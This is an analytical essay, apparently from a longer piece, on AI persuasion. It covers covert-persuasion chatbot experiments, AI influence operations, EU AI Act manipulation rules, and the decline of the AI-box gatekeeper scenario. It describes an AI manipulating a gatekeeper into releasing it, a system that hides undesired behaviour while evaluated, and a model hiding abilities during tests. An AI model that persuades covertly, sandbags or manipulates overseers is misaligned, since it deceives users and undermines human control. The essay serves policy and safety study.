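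The decay of the effect makes the results less alarming for elections, because most of a voter's change of mind may wear off before polling day. It offers little reassurance about a gatekeeper either, who has to stay persuaded only long enough to release the AI.

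## Do the effects appear in everyday use?

Outside a study, people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, so a chatbot meant to influence their political views has to wait for the subject to come up or raise it. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence of what happens then.

### A chatbot with a hidden side

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a new chatbot. Those who already used another chatbot could have it summarize their preferences for the new one. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking political claims, which were meant to get them used to the new chatbot. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

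The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received confidential instructions to take the opposite side from the user on a universal basic income. If a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two making its case, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

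Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. AI companies also have some interest in the policy. Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, and the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about half a point. The researchers also treated one question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot. On that measure, the covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point and the overt conversation gained 21.

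The covert chatbot may have had no effect. The result of 0.034 passes the test the researchers registered, which looked only for movement towards the chatbot's side, but the usual 95% confidence interval just reaches zero. For the ballot question, the interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

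### Why covert persuasion did so little

Many people never came across the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggested questions about economics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the topic, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

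The message also had little effect on the people who received it. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is less than 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If the instruction affected only those people, the whole group's average shift of 0.034 came from about half of its members, so their own average shift was about twice as large. The paper's estimate is 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

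These figures roughly separate the two causes. If the covert mentions had worked as well as the overt conversation, the group would have moved by about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. Missing the message therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message removed about four-fifths of what was left. The paper stresses how rarely persuasive conversations arise, but by its numbers the weakness of the message reduced the effect by a larger proportion.

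The two causes aren't independent, though, because a chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't say much. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. Some of the effect probably also faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the message in the last day before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, twice the overall figure. But these people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

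More exposure didn't clearly make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This compares roughly two brief mentions with one, so we can learn very little from it about the effect of twenty.

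Before the launch, Velez and colleagues ran an ordinary survey experiment about basic income and found that both models on the platform could persuade people. DeepSeek V3.2, the default, moved people's opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82.

A pilot test on the same platform is less reassuring than the main result. For about a week, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media benefits mental health, while others used one instructed to be balanced. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media. In the survey that followed, the first group was 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second. The gap fell to 0.10 three weeks later and had almost gone by the final survey. So a chatbot with a hidden aim can change people's views when they have a reason to talk about the subject. A company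 that wanted to influence an election might not need its chatbot to bring up politics if enough users did so themselves.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were also more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it, and their willingness to keep using it was about 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues argue that a company using covert persuasion would risk losing customers, and that arguing more forcefully would make the attempt easier to detect.

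This deterrent looks fairly weak, because the drop is small and only just statistically significant. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the message count is weak evidence because the researchers were paying for regular use. An owner who cared more about an election than about revenue might also accept a slightly less popular product.

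The researchers list reasons why their result could be too high or too low. They picked an easy issue, paid people to keep chatting and added features that created openings for persuasion, so they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they deliberately gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, while a determined company could train a model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. They had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, a short time compared with the long attachments to companion chatbots that worried Beth Barnes in 2021.

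Nobody knows how long even the small effect lasted, because the team cancelled a planned follow-up survey once it saw the first results.

### How often do people discuss elections with chatbots?

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

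Velez and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that chances to persuade voters are rare. But the figures are from September, weeks before the election. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. That is roughly ten times the September share, and a change of mind on Election Day has the least time to fade before the person votes.

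Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put the share at less than 0.5% for most of 2024 and just over 1% shortly before the election. Those figures cover all the company's products, including software that other businesses build on Claude, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Politics, broadly defined | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall, all products | Not given | Under 0.5% |
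| Weeks before the 2024 election, all products | Not given | Just over 1% |
| 21–27 September 2026, US Claude.ai | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026, US Claude.ai | About 10% | Over 5% |

A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In the field experiment, the chatbot brought up basic income in one conversation in thirty, yet most of the group saw the topic at least once. On the same platform, Velez and colleagues classified 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) as about the midterms. That is nearly one for every two participants over eight weeks, although a few enthusiasts may well have had most of them.

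These figures also come from one company's users. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* points out that pollsters rarely ask about political uses of chatbots, so it is hard to check whether users of other products behave similarly.

When people do ask a chatbot for political advice, it doesn't have to bring up the subject itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced. The voter had asked for strategic options, and nothing suggests that anyone had instructed Claude to favour Bass, so this was probably ordinary advice, but a chatbot with hidden instructions would have had the same opportunity to influence her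 vote.

### What propagandists have done with AI

Governments and their contractors have tried to use chatbots for propaganda, but the documented effects are modest. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues concluded that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. They thought this use might increase as AI became more capable.

That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations whose accounts the company had banned. In the Russian one, operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that they had produced much of its published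 research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

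OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a 1-to-6 scale, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian articles scored 4 and the comments 2. These scores mainly reflect how far an operation spread, and a widely read story may still change few minds. OpenAI also warned against believing the Russian operators' internal reports, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

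AI seems to have saved these propagandists some work without giving them a new kind of power. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Survey experiments test chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, but the operators mostly weren't using them that way. Of the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

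All this evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI can see what people do with its own models but not with a model they have downloaded, and the most successful covert campaign might be one that nobody has found. The lack of documented large-scale manipulation is therefore some evidence that it is rare, but weaker evidence than it would be if such manipulation were easy to spot.

### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

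A persuasive message's average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on them. If a conversation with a model moves people by 10 points and 1% of voters have such a conversation, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. Making the model a fifth more persuasive would raise this to 0.12 points, while getting another 1% of voters to have the conversation would raise it to 0.2.

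Exposure also has much more room to grow than persuasiveness. It could in principle rise a hundredfold from 1%, but a conversation that already moves people by 10 points can't become a hundred times more persuasive. In the *Science* study, models trained with ten times the computation were only slightly more persuasive. In the field experiment, a news item and some suggested questions nearly doubled the share of people who came across the topic in three weeks.

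The effect also depends on who receives the message. Velez and colleagues expect those who raise politics with chatbots to be the most politically engaged people, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. If they are right, multiplying a survey experiment's average effect by the number of political conversations would overstate the total effect.

This argument partly supports OpenAI's view that monitoring after release can work better than testing before it, since a company can't measure real exposure until people use the product. Covert persuasion also has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could check for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers.

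The argument offers no comfort about a gatekeeper. Someone whose job is to talk to a confined AI is fully exposed from the start.

### Could a small effect decide an election?

Velez and colleagues concede that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If one voter in a hundred switches sides in a two-way vote, the gap between the sides changes by two percentage points. But the one-point estimate applies to a group in which everyone used the manipulated chatbot. If only a fifth of voters used it, the gap would change by 0.4 points, even if the effect on them were as large as in the experiment.

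Some elections are closer than that. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. With a margin that small, almost anything could have decided the result, including the weather or the ballot layout. A manipulator usually can't know in advance which contests will be so close, but the owner of a popular chatbot might not need to, because one hidden instruction could reach users in every contest at almost no extra cost.

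Chatbot use is also growing. McQue cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. More users would mean more exposure even if each conversation became no more persuasive.

The risk may be greatest in contests that get little attention. Anthropic found that most people wanted information about the midterms, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and a few hundred votes can decide the result in a small district. Users also raise the subject themselves, whereas the covert chatbot in the field experiment mostly had to wait for someone to bring it up.

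## How far does politics explain the shift?

According to the political explanation, attention moved to mass persuasion because a government can worry about manipulated elections without believing that anyone will ever build a superintelligence. Ministers, funders and journalists already understood how someone might mislead voters, but few took seriously the idea of a machine persuading someone to let it out of a laboratory. Researchers who studied voters would therefore have found money and readers more easily.

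The best evidence that politics explains the shift would be documents in which lawmakers or funders ask for work on elections and give their reasons. Publication dates are much weaker evidence because the United States holds national elections every two years, so every study appears within a year of one.

### From 2016 to the 2026 midterms

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media. Facebook later estimated that as many as 126 million of its users might have seen the agency's posts. In February 2018 the US special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged the agency and 13 Russians over the operation. A month later, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, which had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

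The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI came out in the same month as Mueller's charges. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, a month after Trump took office. This timing fits the political explanation well, although the report also dealt with hacking and physical attacks. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal peaked after the report appeared, so it probably strengthened a concern researchers already had.

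Later evidence gave little reason to think that either operation had changed many votes. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with their answers to repeated surveys during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only Twitter, not Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked.

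The UK's data protection regulator closed its investigation of Cambridge Analytica in 2020. It reported that the firm had mostly used well-known methods, and that some of the firm's staff had doubted how well those methods worked. Ordinary campaigning seemed to persuade few people. In 2018 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who later worked on the eight-week field experiment, pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact. Their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero.

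The political explanation can still hold despite this, because politicians and funders only had to believe that manipulation had worked or soon would. Concern rose again in 2024, when the United States, the European Union and India held elections. EUbusiness reported that, before the European vote, the European Commission issued guidelines to online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU on reducing risks such as manipulation and disinformation. That September, 57% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the presidential candidates. By the 2026 midterms, campaigns were using chatbots to text voters.

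### How Europe came to ban manipulation

European law contains the fullest written record of lawmakers' worries. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to ban AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A second clause protected people who were vulnerable because of age or disability.

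*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports two examples that the Commission gave in briefings: an inaudible sound that made lorry drivers keep driving for longer than was safe, and a talking doll that encouraged a child to try dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both bordered on the fantastical, and neither involved elections.

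They also expected the ban to have little effect. It covered harm to individuals but not to society, and few companies would admit to intending to distort anyone's behaviour. EU consumer law already prohibited much of the same conduct.

Campaigners then brought elections into the argument. In the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), the policy researcher Risto Uuk asked lawmakers to ban every manipulative technique, not only subliminal ones, because people consciously notice most of what an AI shows them. For example, an AI that works out when someone is thirsty and shows them a soft-drink advert at that moment is exploiting a weakness, but the advert isn't subliminal. Uuk also wanted the ban to cover harm to society, including harm to the democratic process. He cited Cambridge Analytica as proof that AI had already influenced political opinions, although the British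 regulator had cast doubt on the firm's abilities more than a year earlier.

The institute is a non-profit concerned with existential risks, including those from advanced AI. It took superintelligence seriously, but the dangers it presented to lawmakers were those facing voters, teenagers and consumers. It may have adapted its case to what politicians would listen to, as the political explanation predicts, or it may have thought that these dangers were real too.

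Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on confining an oracle AI, also joined the debate about the ban as a co-author of *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). The paper called for the law to recognise harm to a person's time and to their "right to an un-manipulated opinion".

The European Parliament accepted some of these criticisms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Parliament's amendments extended the ban to deceptive and purposefully manipulative techniques, unintended effects, and financial harm. They also extended it to groups of people, but the stated reason was to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers did not extend the ban to cover harm to society.

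### What the ban covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the main clause of Article 5 into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they wouldn't otherwise have decided.
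- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If a campaign chatbot tricks someone into voting for a different candidate, the first three conditions may well hold, but the fourth, significant harm, is harder to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm, and a misled voter may suffer none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly suggests that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* that the guidelines contain no concrete examples about elections.

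The Commission says the ban is meant to protect people's autonomy and dignity. Its examples are mostly about products and fraud, such as a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Fear for elections may have helped widen the ban, but it doesn't explain why the Commission proposed one.

One of the Commission's examples of deception is closer to the older worry about AI. The example is a system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The ban can apply to such a system even if no human intended the deception. But the Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so an AI that manipulated its gatekeeper inside a laboratory would probably be exempt.

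Another part of the Act does mention elections. Under a provision that Parliament proposed in 2023, AI systems are high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers have to meet extra requirements. This provision is the clearest sign in the Act that lawmakers had voters in mind. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) argues that it is weak, because intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission has also proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

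### Why manipulation is in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. One was Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules.

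The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records how these experts chose the risks. They considered how quickly the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. They also asked whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether developers could assess it, and whether anybody had already shown how to assess parts of it. They included "large-scale, harmful manipulation" in their list, with election interference as an example.

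This is better evidence about motive than any coincidence of dates, and it supports two explanations. The drafters had elections in mind, and they also deliberately favoured risks that companies could test. Testability can't have been decisive, though, because they also listed the loss of human oversight. Their check for international recognition was not very independent, since one of the reports they relied on was the interim version of Bengio's own.

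Politics then began to push the other way. The next draft made it voluntary for companies to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the Act called such changes "dangerous, undemocratic", as American companies lobbied harder against parts of the Act. Two members of the European Parliament acknowledge in CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* that lobbying and geopolitics shaped the drafting. The European Partnership for Democracy says that civil society organisations made up only 11% of the participants, while nearly half came from industry.

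The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) keeps harmful manipulation as one of four named risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It omits the election example but still mentions democratic processes. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

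The last three words of that definition could also cover the gatekeeper. The drafters may have been thinking of ministers and generals, but a person who can release a dangerous AI surely makes high-stakes decisions. A company could therefore test whether its model can talk a determined employee into releasing it, and count the test as part of its work on manipulation. The Code also lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a possible source of any systemic risk, which would include loss of control.

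Companies that sign the Code agree to demanding tests. The results must hold outside the test setting, so a survey experiment alone may not be enough. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

### Who enforces these rules?

National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, are responsible for enforcing the ban. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million.

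The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, said the office could enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the office can demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. According to the firm, the office's powers also cover prohibited practices.

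The European Commission has so far taken a cooperative approach, describing technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" for checking whether they comply. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and the experts who led the drafting wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

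The Code has already had some effect. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote manipulation back into its published rules to meet legal requirements. This is the best example of politics directly changing what a company does about persuasion, but it happened eight years after the 2018 report, so it can't explain how the shift began.

### Who paid for the research?

If politics drove the research, much of the money should have come from governments and politically minded funders, and the studies should focus on elections. The main studies only partly fit this pattern.

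| Study | Who ran or funded it | Subjects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's tests of GPT-3 | CSET | Sanctions on China and other themes of real disinformation | 2021, not a US election year |
| Anthropic's comparison of its models | Anthropic | 56 claims on which few people had fixed opinions | April 2024, before the US presidential election |
| The *Nature* study of voters | Led by academics | Candidates in national elections | During campaigns in 2024 and 2025 |
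| The *Science* study | Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere | 707 political issues | 2025, the year after a UK general election |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Public policy, investments and health | 2026, not tied to an election |
| Velez and colleagues | Coefficient Giving | Universal basic income | June to October 2026, before the US midterms |

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a government supporting this research, but its work on persuasion doesn't show that officials had dismissed the more extreme dangers. The British government founded the institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries and the EU warned that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm.

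Coefficient Giving fits the political explanation even less well. It took catastrophic AI risk seriously long before most governments did, and it has supported two of the teams in the table, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the gatekeeper because superintelligence sounded absurd. It also provided $55 million to set up CSET in 2019, but that money was for research on technology and security in general, so it is weak evidence about persuasion.

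Companies had a more direct political reason to study manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, calls manipulation "of particular importance to regulators" and quotes the draft ban. Akbulut and colleagues also mention regulators' interest and discuss both the Act and the Code when they explain how to define harm. These passages show that the researchers knew what regulators wanted, but not that the researchers would have ignored manipulation otherwise.

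The choice of topics is ambiguous evidence too. Most of the early studies were about politics, but topics such as a smoking ban or a carbon tax also suit experiments, because people disagree about them and discussing them does no harm. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment in the months before the midterms but chose a policy that was not prominent in the campaign, partly because AI companies have an interest in it. They worried about democracy, but also about the companies' power.

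Research has since spread well beyond elections. Akbulut and colleagues added investments and health partly because earlier work had concentrated on public policy, and other teams have tested shopping and charitable giving. Politics may explain why researchers started with voters, but it can't easily account for their later work on topics such as food supplements.

### Motives and coincidences

A simple political explanation does not easily explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI made the change five months after a presidential election in which most Americans had worried about AI and false information, and about three weeks after the European lawmakers' complaint. Goldman and Kahn noted that the decision resembled the weakening of the European draft.

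OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its rules because persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. The change in American politics may have influenced the decision, since a company might have had less reason to look for political manipulation under a president who was hostile to policing online speech. But the political explanation is very hard to test if both adding persuasion to the rules and removing it count as evidence for it.

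Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation raises a similar problem, because the company added it two months after the final Code appeared. The Code may well have influenced the threshold, since Google had signed it, but DeepMind's researchers had been designing tests of manipulation since at least 2023.

The documents show that fear for elections influenced some important decisions. The Future of Life Institute gave it as one reason for widening the ban, and the experts drafting the Code used election interference to explain what they meant by manipulation. The other half of the political explanation is that people avoided the gatekeeper scenario because they found superintelligence hard to take seriously. This rests almost entirely on inference. It is plausible for the years around 2018, when few governments discussed such things, but much less so for 2025, when the Code put manipulation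 and loss of control on the same list.

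## How far do public release and new researchers explain the shift?

In the gatekeeper scenario, whoever builds a powerful AI seals it off and has somebody guard it. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and sold the public access to them, so AI that could argue well was soon talking to millions of people. Meanwhile, political scientists and psychologists began to study AI persuasion, and few of them seem to have come from the circles that worried about superintelligence. Either change could have shifted attention from the gatekeeper to mass persuasion without anyone deciding that the older worry was mistaken.

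### The guard nobody posted

Yudkowsky now treats the sealed box as outdated. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares recall that sceptics once expected developers to confine a dangerous AI and let only trained, suspicious gatekeepers talk to it. They call this idea "rather quaint" today. Laboratories don't give models internet access during training, but the computers they train them on are connected. Afterwards they let the models run code, search the web and read people's email. They do this because a connected AI makes more money, not because an AI persuaded them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one.

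Yudkowsky and Soares also give the gatekeeper claim a smaller part in their argument. They imagine an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is to use its advice to build technology no human could invent. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI can act on the world through her even if she never agrees to release it. They say people often mistake this for the claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but they mention Yudkowsky's old game only in a footnote. Alice is closer to the masters in Vinge's 1993 story, who freed their prisoner by taking its advice.

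Confining AI to a box was going out of fashion even before ChatGPT. In spring 2022 *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a LessWrong post, defended confining an oracle but already called this an "old idea". It cited the AI-box experiment and proposed several defences against persuasion. Operators would keep the AI's answers short, tell it as little as possible about themselves, and often restart it from scratch so that it couldn't learn about the person asking. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) had gone further, suggesting that beyond some level of intelligence nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI. These precautions conflict with the design of commercial chatbots, which hold two-way conversations and are usually more helpful if they answer at length and know something about the user.

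In 2023, Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for something no gatekeeper could provide, a worldwide shutdown of the large computer clusters that companies use to train the most powerful models. He might have made one exception, for AI that developers trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, and stopped training before it could talk or plan. Such an AI could hardly persuade a gatekeeper, but he was ready to drop the exception if it complicated matters.

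Some critics think Yudkowsky's side helped bring this situation about. For years its standard reply to proposals for a box was that it wouldn't hold a superintelligence. Few people then pressed companies to use one anyway, although even an imperfect box might have given people more time or some warning. This complaint about priorities is fair, but it doesn't explain much of what companies did. They had strong commercial reasons to connect their models, and a better reputation for boxes probably wouldn't have outweighed them.

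### The people who still decide

Gatekeepers arguably still exist. Companies test new models before release, and a fairly small number of people decide whether the public gets them. Akbulut and colleagues present their manipulation tests partly as a way to govern such decisions.

Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, the people who decide whether to release a model haven't resolved to refuse. Their company has already spent a great deal on the model and wants to sell it. Customers and competitors add to the pressure, so the model doesn't have to argue for its own release. It could still influence the decision, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test, but that would be a different kind of deception from persuading a reluctant guard.

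Releasing a chatbot to the public also differs from letting an AI out of a sealed box. The box limits who can talk to the AI and keeps it in one place. A company that sells access to a chatbot gives up the first protection but keeps the second, since the model still runs on computers that the company controls and can switch off. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is much more like opening the box. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that theft could have the same result. A thief could copy stolen weights across the whole internet, which is impossible with a physical object like a centrifuge.

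So companies have abandoned only part of the old premise, since they still try to confine some unreleased models. One of OpenAI's escaped in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and it didn't need to persuade a guard either.

Burtell and Woodside describe a case close to the gatekeeper scenario. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. As he talked to it, he came to believe it was sentient, though Google hadn't intended LaMDA to convince him of anything. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine went public.

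Lemoine had not resolved to resist LaMDA, and he apparently had no power to free it. His employer overruled him, as early critics of the AI-box games had expected a sensible institution to do. Burtell and Woodside use the case to show that AI can persuade people by accident, before discussing romantic chatbots and advertising. Subscribers to Yudkowsky's mailing list in 2002 would probably have read it as a story about keeping an AI confined.

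### Do the dates fit?

ChatGPT was released too late to have started the shift, but other chatbots had already reached a mass audience. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in 2014, had 660 million users by 2020, according to Burtell and Woodside. By the company's own count, Xiaoice's conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

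This doesn't seem to have set off a wave of persuasion experiments like the recent one. A large audience was apparently not enough. Researchers also needed a model that outsiders could use and that could write arguments for a carbon tax on request. GPT-3 met both conditions, and Bai and colleagues were already generating messages with it a month before ChatGPT appeared.

The reference list in the preprint of the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues fits this account. It includes hardly any research on AI persuasion from before 2023, apart from a 2022 experiment with a chatbot that supplied counterarguments. Researchers tend to cite recent work, so the list probably exaggerates how suddenly the field grew. Even so, access to capable models looks like a good explanation for the growth.

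### New authors and new journals

Many of the new researchers brought their questions from the study of campaigns and social media. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether AI would make it cheap to tailor arguments to individuals. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage. Later, larger experiments found that personal details helped much less, but both sets of researchers were concerned about microtargeting, a worry unrelated to confinement.

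| Work | Who wrote it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's essay, 1993 | A mathematician and novelist | A symposium sponsored by NASA |
| Yudkowsky's AI-box page, 2002 | A research fellow at the Singularity Institute | His own website, after games announced on a mailing list |
| Chalmers's paper, 2010 | A philosopher | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| The Oracle AI paper, 2012 | Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and computing |
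| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University | *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Princeton | *Nature Human Behaviour* |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers in sociology, psychology and public policy, mostly at Stanford | *Nature Communications* |
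| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and four universities | *Science* |

Some of the newer authors don't regard AI as the danger. A political scientist can be interested in how persuasion works without having any view on superintelligence. Argyle and colleagues, for example, used language models largely to test older theories about persuasion, such as whether people change their minds more when they have to think an argument through.

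The table also partly reflects what each kind of work needed to be published, as well as who was worried about what. *Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour* publish measurements, and nobody could have sent them the result of five secret conversations.

### What the papers cite

Computer scientists who wrote about confining AI cited the AI-box experiment. *The AGI Containment Problem* uses Yudkowsky's wins as evidence that people are easy to manipulate, and says that others replicated them. That reading is generous, since two of his five gatekeepers refused to let him out. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) lists Yudkowsky's page and Tuxedage's account of winning.

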